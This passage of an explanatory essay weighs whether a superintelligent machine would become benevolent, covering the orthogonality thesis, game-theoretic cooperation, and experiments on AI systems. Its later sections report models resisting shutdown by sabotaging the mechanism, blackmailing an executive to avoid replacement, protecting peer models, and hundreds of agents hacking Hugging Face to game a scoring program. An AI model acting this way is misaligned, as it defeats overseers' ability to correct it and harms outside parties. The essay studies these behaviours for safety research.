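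The first shortages could arise through ordinary purchases, without a machine seizing anything. Companies that run AI already buy electricity and land in the same markets as households and farmers, and can outbid them if computing is profitable enough. Governments can still decide how much power a data centre may use, who pays for new power lines and which land is kept for growing food. They can do so without knowing whether a future machine's goals could ever be fully satisfied.

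## Whether greater intelligence would lead to less competitive goals

The takeover argument usually treats a machine's final goal, such as fetching coffee or making paperclips, as fixed. Some optimists think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would examine such a goal, see that it was petty or greedy, and give it up. They think the machine might either discover moral truths and start acting on them, or keep its own goals but work out that cooperation serves them better than conflict.

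The moral version has some intuitive appeal. Dung (2024) explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that more intelligent people tend to learn and reason better, so one would expect them to reason better about morality too. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Dung names Werner Heisenberg as an exception, and the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark openly supported Hitler. A bigger problem is that all these scientists were human and had grown up among people they cared about, so their record can't show how intelligence would affect a mind that started without any sympathy.

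The online essay *The Superwisdom Thesis* makes the much bolder claim that intelligence and good judgement were never separate. It argues that a mind that recognises something better than itself wants to improve, and invents ways to do so. A machine capable of recursive self-improvement must therefore be able to recognise objective value, which the essay attributes to whatever helps complex systems arise and flourish. Turning Earth's living things into computer hardware would destroy billions of years of accumulated complexity, so a truly intelligent machine would refuse to do it. The essay predicts that such a machine would value and protect humans, because their longing to surpass themselves brought it into existence. On this view, the greatest danger is trying to control the machine, because control would preserve human limitations in a far more powerful form.

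The essay's evidence is that very different minds and processes arrive at the same solutions. Bees and engineers both use hexagons, for example, because hexagons divide a flat surface into equal cells with the least wall. (They need about 7% less than squares, not the 15% the essay gives.) But the hexagon is only the best shape for a particular purpose, and an army could use it to store ammunition. Such examples suggest that intelligent minds will agree about the best means to an end, but don't show that they will agree about which ends are worth pursuing.

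### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

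The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire, which gives the thesis some support. If he was right, a machine that learned a moral truth would act on it only if it already wanted to do what is right. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have another desire strong enough to override the moral belief. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the belief. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

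Bostrom also considers the objection that some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight headache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be a superb planner. Even if full rationality includes seeing what really matters, a machine could lack that ability and still be powerful enough to be dangerous.

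Because the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, it doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people slide from possibility to likelihood and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. An optimist can accept that a brilliant and greedy machine is possible but think that nobody is likely to build one. Dung discusses a reason for this optimism suggested by the philosopher Peter Railton, which is that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, developers who trained a machine to be very intelligent would usually give it some moral sensitivity in the process. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, and only evidence about how machines learn could settle it.

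### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, each on its most plausible reading. In the first premise, they take superintelligence to mean general intelligence, something like human intelligence but greater. In the second, they take intelligence to be instrumental, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal the system already has. If the premises use "intelligence" in these different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

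Using one sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument doesn't help, in their view. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. People sometimes decide on ethical grounds that a goal is wrong and drop it, and a machine that far surpassed people at nearly everything should be able to do the same. If "intelligence" means only instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. Programs that play Go better than any human already exist, and they pose no threat because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

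Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program, which would have to consider much more than Go to become dangerous. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a machine that can work out that being switched off would stop it winning should also be able to ask whether the game is worth playing.

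The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), replying that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought a human can, including thoughts about ethics, but he doesn't expect it to accept all of them. An intelligent person is less likely than a foolish one to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, because the belief is false. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins". In that sense, it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it if both lead to the same number of wins, and an intelligent machine would recognise this.

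The same reasoning applies when the machine reflects on its final goal. Just as the coffee robot has a reason not to switch to tea, a machine that wants paperclips would nearly always keep that goal, because it would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by the number of paperclips that resulted. Häggström describes an exception in which a far stronger AI captures the machine and orders it to care about ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find if the machine refuses, and promises to maintain a mountain-sized pile of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The machine changes its goal only because doing so results in more paperclips.

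The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view of what is valuable. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal can't have been to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. His answer is consistent, but it doesn't establish which kind of goal a real machine would have. People seem to have the flexible kind. Häggström thinks this may be because they are confused about what they want, and he suggests that the closest human equivalent of the paperclip machine is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. A machine trained on human writing might pick up some of that confusion.

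Dung also suggests that people differ from machines because the true final goals of humans may be basic drives such as hunger, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers who starve themselves to death for a cause are a counterexample. His evidence from AI research is better. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any score, and programs that play video games sometimes collect points by moving in circles forever. But as Turner has warned, maximising a score in training isn't the same as having that score as a goal. Dung also leaves open whether every scoring rule would allow a system to learn to solve a very wide range of real problems.

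Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to take over the world could also think about its goals, but they don't show that doing so would lead it to change them. As Dung puts it, the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral understanding, so a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no desire to act on their conclusions.

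### Whether moral knowledge would change what a machine does

Häggström leaves one way out for the optimist. His argument fails if three claims about morality are all true:

- Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones.
- Any such agent that knows what morality requires will do it.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but can't rule it out. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. For example, someone who gives it a one-in-five chance, and thinks it would make AI safe if true, should lower a 10% estimate of the risk to 8%.

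Philosophers disagree about these claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, which is roughly the first claim. Only 41% accepted or leaned toward moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

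Dung argues that a superintelligence might not be safe even if internalism is true. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists allow that such a person could exist, but say that she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls an act wrong, perhaps because she only means that other people call it wrong. This doesn't make her any less intelligent. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely mean what it said. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override moral ones.

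An optimist could reply that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement lacks some knowledge, so it isn't superintelligent. That may be a fair use of the word, but it wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

Even a machine that acted on moral truths would not necessarily compete less for resources. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that supposes morality requires as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A perfectly moral machine would then have reason, without any greed, to turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to produce pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the best outcome, though they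 don't endorse that conclusion.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a possibility between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. A machine that kept revising its goals might eventually settle on one of a limited number of them. The orthogonality thesis is right if the machine could settle on almost any goal, and the Tall Order is right if every machine would settle on the same one. If there were a dozen possible final goals, for example, developers would need to find out which were good for people and start the machine with a goal close to one of those.

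### When cooperation pays

A machine might also avoid conflict for selfish reasons, without discovering any moral truths. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives a player's points for each combination of choices, along with the letter usually used for that payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
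|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (*R*, the reward) | 0 (*S*, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | 5 (*T*, the temptation) | 1 (*P*, the punishment) |

If they play only once, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3. This can change if they might meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

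$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects now gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round, for an expected total of

$$T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P},$$

which for these payoffs is $(5-3)/(5-1)$, or one half. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating is worth 12 points and defecting 8. With a 25% chance, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3.

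Meeting this condition makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither can gain by being the first to cooperate, however long the game is likely to last. More intelligent players might be better at starting to cooperate and continuing to do so, and economists have tested this on people.

### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran experiments with 792 people at the University of Warwick, using several games and several ways of grouping the players. In the main comparison, people took a reasoning test and returned two days later to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. High scorers played with high scorers and low scorers with low scorers, without knowing how the experimenters had grouped them. Mutual cooperation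 paid each player 48 units a round, and mutual defection paid 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the partner got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, and when a game ended, each player got a new partner.

By the formula, cooperation can last in this game if the chance of another round is at least 8% (2/25), and the game easily met that condition. Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. The high scorers' cooperation rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' rate stayed at around 40%.

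The high scorers don't seem to have been nicer people. The two groups gave similar answers when the experimenters asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. Agreeableness, the personality trait that includes trust and altruism, did increase cooperation, but only for a while. Proto and colleagues think the low scorers more often failed to carry out a good strategy. A player who defects gains 2 units at once but can lose 23 in each later round, and some players took the immediate gain. Intelligence had a strong effect in games with this kind of trade-off between present and future. The experiments are therefore good evidence that intelligence helps people pursue their long-term interests, but not that it gives them better goals.

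In a later experiment, reported in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) tested what happens when people of different ability play together. They used the same payoffs with 214 people in Heidelberg and placed about half of them in mixed groups. Over the first 20 games, groups of low scorers cooperated about 22% less often than mixed groups, and groups of high scorers about 10% more often. After that, mixed groups did as well as groups of high scorers, while groups of low scorers remained behind. So the low scorers learned to cooperate by playing with the high scorers, and earned more as a result.

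The high scorers earned less and were less forgiving in mixed groups than among themselves. If a partner defected while they cooperated, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less able players make more mistakes, and more mistakes make harsh strategies more advantageous. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's ability reduced cooperation, and that the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred slightly different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred one.

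These results are a little discouraging for humans, who would make many more mistakes than a superintelligence and couldn't hide them. However, when high and low scorers played together at Warwick, their earnings converged, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the others. But the rules gave everyone the same options, so no player, however clever, could take away a partner's ability to defect in return.

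### When one side becomes far stronger

Cooperation in these games depends on retaliation. Suppose that the weaker side can retaliate only with probability $q$, and that otherwise the stronger side can defect in every round and keep getting $T$. If the stronger side defects, its expected total is now

$$T + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left[qP + (1-q)T\right].$$

Comparing this with $R/(1-\delta)$ gives a stricter condition for cooperation:

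$$\delta q \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance of another round multiplied by the chance of retaliation must be at least one half.

| Chance that the weaker side can retaliate | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% |
| Less than 50% | Cooperation never pays |

The stronger side might also have little to fear from a conflict. If open conflict left it with 3 points a round, the same as cooperating, it would lose nothing by defecting. And if it could destroy the weaker side, it could choose whether there was another round.

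A selfish machine that understood all this would cooperate with people only while it needed them or they could hurt it. Greater intelligence would make it better at recognising when neither was true any longer. Years of good behaviour by such a machine would therefore be weak evidence of how it would act after becoming much stronger. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, similarly conclude that self-interest does not reliably make intelligent machines benevolent, and that a machine is unlikely to become benevolent unless people design it to be.

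Other machines could restore the balance if they were strong enough to punish one that attacked humans. But they might decide that its treatment of humans did not concern them, much as a legal system can protect only its own members.

The machine could also make keeping its promises a final goal, as Bostrom suggests, while people still had something to offer it. Its promise to people would then hold after it no longer needed them. But people would have to be able to check that it had adopted this goal. In Häggström's story, the captor can read the paperclip machine's goal because the captor is the more intelligent of the two, whereas humans would be less intelligent than the machine they were trying to read.

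## What tests of AI systems show about greed, self-preservation and cooperation

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models by putting a model in a situation where it loses points by sharing, or where obeying an order would end its work, and counting how often it shares or obeys. Explaining the result is harder. If a model disables a program that would have switched it off, it may have learned a drive to survive from human writing, or it may need to stay on to finish its task. It may also be playing a part, because the test reads like a story about a machine that fights back, or it may have received conflicting instructions and misjudged which mattered more. The table shows how changes to the test could help distinguish these explanations.

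| Possible cause | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| A drive learned from human writing | The behaviour continues whatever the task, and even without one |
| A step towards finishing a task | It stops once the task is finished, or if the task doesn't require it |
| Role-play | It changes with the story around the test |
| Confusion about instructions | It stops when the instructions state clearly what takes priority |

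Several causes can act together, and one change can remove more than one of them. A clear order to allow shutdown would help a confused model, but it could also stop resistance from a model that understood the situation and prioritized obeying over its task.

### Sharing in economic games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether models become more or less generous when they reason before answering. In one test, a public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps all of them or puts all of them into a common pot. The pot doubles, and all four players share it equally. If $k$ of the other players contribute, a player who contributes ends up with $50(k+1)$ points, and a player who doesn't ends up with $100 + 50k$. Keeping the points always earns a player 50 more, although everyone gets 200 if all contribute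 and 100 if nobody does.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it work through five or six reasoning steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one trial the last step included a reminder to "ensure self-interest", which the game's rules did not require.

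Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, running each model through each game 100 times. The table includes the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Model | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good | Average gift in dictator game |
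|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50 points |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% | 30 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended thinking) | 96% | 93% | 32 points |

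Reasoning reduced generosity in every pair, but the differences between companies were just as large. Claude almost always cooperated even when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even when it didn't. So whether a model cooperates doesn't depend only on whether it reasons.

The word "greed" in the title comes from a study of people, and it overstates what the experiment can show. Keeping the points is the textbook answer in a game played once by self-interested players, and a model trained on textbooks may give it because it looks like the answer the experimenter wants. The dictator game is more informative because giving points away earns nothing back. A player that wanted only points would give none, but the reasoning models gave away between 28 and 42 points on average.

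The experiment also included a rough test for a dominance drive, though Li and Shirado didn't design it as one. The model is told that it gave its partner 50 points, which were doubled, and that the partner gave nothing back, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then pay 6 points to take 30 away from the partner, which would narrow the gap by 24. A player who cared about rank would find this attractive. GPT-4o paid in 13 of 100 trials and o1 in 4. Gemini and DeepSeek models paid much more often, perhaps to punish unfairness. But in all four families the reasoning version paid less often than the ordinary one, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning brought out a wish to beat others.

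In a last experiment, groups of four models played ten rounds of the public goods game without being told how many rounds there would be. Groups of GPT-4o cooperated almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. (These totals seem to count only a group's gains from the pot, which can't exceed 4,000.) In groups with two of each, cooperation settled below 50%. The o1 models earned more than their GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but they would have earned even more in a group where everyone contributed.

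The o1 models were therefore not very good at pursuing their own interests. Suppose that the other three players contribute until someone defects and then stop forever. A player who contributes gets 200 points a round, while one who defects gets 250 once and 100 in each later round. By the formula for repeated games, contributing pays if the chance of another round is at least

$$\frac{250-200}{250-100} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

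The more intelligent people in the Warwick experiments learned to think ahead in this way. The o1 models had less information, because they were not told in advance that the game would continue, but after every round they were told that they would play again with the same group.

Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because developers train them to suit human users. They trace the selfish reasoning partly to techniques that researchers first developed to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and they don't claim that reasoning models can't cooperate. Researchers could test the idea by training copies of the same model to reason on different material, such as competitive games for some and joint projects for others, and checking whether the copies share differently.

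### Scarcity in a simulated world

Points in a game are worth nothing to a model, so some researchers have simulated life-and-death stakes. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a 30-by-30 grid where every step uses energy and agents die when they run out. Agents can collect energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions describe these options but give the agents no goal.

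When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o agents shared a lot, attacked occasionally, and kept exploring although they had enough energy. GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and tried to reproduce often, but they mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit of 60, as if their goal could be satisfied.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. An agent that stays still uses one unit a step, so it can live for about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour gains it at most 20 more. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect treasure in the north, but warned that it would have to cross poison and would die soon after stepping on it. The table gives the results of both tests. The middle column shows what happened in the scarcity test after they added one sentence telling the agent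 it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked after the "game" sentence | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
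| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials, even though sharing shortened its life. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model and condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

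Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o became less violent after the "game" sentence because its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, and it no longer believed its survival was at stake. Role-play explains the change at least as well. Without the sentence, the instructions read like the start of a survival story and include a request for the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". One agent told its neighbour "No hard feelings" as it attacked, and another wrote about keeping its "colony" going, although there is no colony in the instructions.

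The poison test makes a general survival drive less likely for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half of the scarcity trials, but it walked into the poison every time its task was to get the treasure. A survival drive strong enough to make it kill should also have made it hesitate to enter the poison. It seems to have pursued survival only when it was given no other goal.

GPT-4o is a better candidate for a survival drive, since it avoided the poison and also launched attacks. But even the agents that obeyed got only about half as far north as on a safe route. If the poison killed them before they reached the treasure, an agent that refused to enter wasn't choosing survival over its task, because it would have failed either way.

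Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. They say it is still unknown whether the agents form real goals or only match patterns. To check whether the word "kill" was responsible, they replaced it with milder wording, which made little difference. A stricter test would keep the same gains and losses but remove all talk of energy, death and offspring. Behaviour that came from role-play should then largely disappear, while a drive to keep going might remain.

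### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked models to solve a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish.

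How often models resisted shutdown depended on the model and on how strong and clear the order to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the order when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions. A survival drive doesn't explain this difference, because the threat to the model was the same wherever the order appeared.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as obedient only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the warning.

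| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini obeyed immediately |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions tell the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions also say that this takes priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The order to shut down comes after the task is finished | 100% |

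Many of the 93% of runs outside the first row's 7% involved harmless steps, such as Gemini trying to submit its answers early, so not all of them show it fighting its shutdown. In the second version, however, it sometimes tried to disable the shutdown program even though the instructions told it to comply.

In 89% of the disobedient runs in that second version, Gemini's written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. This suggests that Gemini disobeyed out of a mixture of confusion and role-play. The mathematics was very easy and the warning was dramatic, so it may have treated the test as an escape room, where a player is supposed to get past whatever blocks the way.

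The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival drive. A model with a drive to survive for its own sake should have resisted most when it learned that it would be wiped and replaced, and should still have resisted after finishing its task. Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, tested 500 times on each version, also obeyed every time in the last three.

These results can't rule out rare exceptions. If a model resists with probability $p$, it will obey in all of 1,000 independent runs with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. For $p = 0.3\%$, that is about 5%, so a resistance rate just below 0.3% could have escaped notice. At that rate, a million runs could produce almost 3,000 cases of resistance. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, so the DeepMind wording may not work as well in other situations.

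If models stop resisting shutdown once their priorities are made clear, that doesn't prove they were merely confused before. A model may have understood that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, resisted for that reason, and stopped only because it gives an explicit order higher priority. That would still be instrumental reasoning of the kind Omohundro described. Researchers on both sides largely accept that the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that a general wish to survive plays little part.

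They still disagree about how reassuring this is. If a model gets its goals only from its instructions, developers can add a rule that humans may always turn it off. But a rule about shutdown doesn't cover other harmful actions that might help a model complete its task, which was Mallah's objection to LeCun's safeguards. In a more demanding test, researchers would give a model a goal through training, then check whether an instruction to allow shutdown overrides it. If it did, developers would have a way to correct goals that went wrong in training.

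### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

The results of an earlier Anthropic experiment are harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. In a simulated company, an AI agent learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Most of the models tested blackmailed the executive in at least some trials. This happened even when the agent had no assigned goal and was told that its replacement had the same aims.

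An agent that cared only about those aims would have had little reason to resist being replaced by a system that shared them. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, which sounds like a learned drive. Others wrote that the new system might not have the same aims, or that replacing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the behaviour came from a wish to survive, from poor reasoning or from suspicion that the situation was a test. The scenario also follows a familiar plot, in which a threatened character happens to know the villain's secret. To test whether the plot prompted the blackmail, researchers could remove the threat of replacement but still give the agent an equally useful secret. If it still blackmailed the executive, the plot would be a more likely cause than self-preservation.

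AI models have sometimes also acted to keep other models from being shut down, a behavior called "peer preservation" in University of California research (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Peer preservation became more common when models knew that other models existed, which is unsurprising because a model can hardly protect one it doesn't know about.

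If the effect is real, it counts against a purely selfish survival drive. But a model might still protect another model because that model is useful for the task. A test could make the other model useless, or replace it with an ordinary program or a human colleague. A model that protected all of them equally would seem averse to harm in general, while one that protected only other AI systems would be closer to the "AI solidarity" that the researchers mention.

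### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In all these experiments, the models may have suspected that nothing real was at stake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had written and done. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

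In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden text as proof. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, because the flaw doesn't allow it. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then joined the attack.

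The agents had already worked out the hidden text without solving their tasks. But they believed the scoring program would reject it unless they appeared to have obtained it through the intended flaw. Many hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked. OpenAI wasn't actually checking how they got the text.

METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

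| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

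For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to understand or gain access to the scoring program, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was judging. The 100 agents also weren't independent, since nearly all were copies of one model and they could read the same messages. The table is therefore better evidence about how one model behaved in one situation than about AI agents in general.

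Even so, greed is a poor description of the agents' recorded behavior. Agents with useful information or stolen login details usually posted them for everyone, often with no benefit to their own task. In the public goods game, o1 had profited from others' contributions without contributing itself, but METR noticed no agents trying to do this with the others' work. However, an agent gives up much less by sharing information than by giving away points. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had trained the agents to work together in certain cases, so their cooperation may not be spontaneous.

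There is little sign of a survival drive either. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own run or ruin their chance of passing, because the result would help the others. Several of them believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had less to lose. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, decided its prospects were probably worth almost nothing, and agreed. Another abandoned its experiment because the risk of failing its task outweighed the small benefit. In each case, the agent considered its chance of passing the test and the value to the group, not how long it would exist.

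The agents also did not seem to care much about rank. A few became coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments. But the agent that had started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer on the same task, because the newcomer had more time left, and it kept cooperating afterwards. Agents did get into conflicts, which METR describes as failures of coordination over shared tools and plans.

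METR found that many agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task and that none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of it, so confusion about what was allowed can't explain the attack. One agent noted that the task was impossible and that others were already attacking, and concluded "We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third stopped a plan to email a researcher because it considered this manipulative, although agents around it were breaking into computers. But such objections rarely changed what agents did.

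Role-play may have contributed, since the agents were in a hacking test and had reason to think like hackers. However, they probably did not mistake the attack for part of the exercise, given what they said about what they were allowed to do. Their talk of peers, fairness and sacrifice could come from human writing, training in teamwork, or both.

The attack looks most like a step towards a passing score. That goal is satiable, because an agent that has passed needs nothing more. But the task was impossible, so the agents could never reach the goal through permitted means, and this led hundreds of them to seek access to other people's computers. Drexler's argument that abundance makes parties more willing to share doesn't address this case, because the agents weren't short of resources.

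The instrumental explanation does not fully account for the agents' behavior, because many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something useful. Two-thirds of those in METR's sample were interested in infrastructure or login details in general. They may have reasoned that access is useful for almost anything, as Bostrom would expect. Alternatively, training may have rewarded persistent searching so often that it became a habit, as in Turner's account of reward. If the agents were reasoning about usefulness, removing impossible tasks and adding a clear way to report them should prevent most such attacks. Those changes might not be enough if searching for access had become a habit, because agents with easy tasks might do it too.

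In the simplest experiment, researchers would give copies of the same model solvable and impossible versions of the same task, and compare how often they look for access they don't need. Researchers could also test versions of the model saved at different stages of training. If the behaviour were already common after the model had learned from text but before it had practised tasks for reward, human writing would be a likely source. If it appeared only later, the rewards would be the most likely cause. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover training, but The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to check whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Only OpenAI can arrange these tests for the Hugging Face attack, because it deactivated and encrypted the main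 model afterwards, and METR could not run it.
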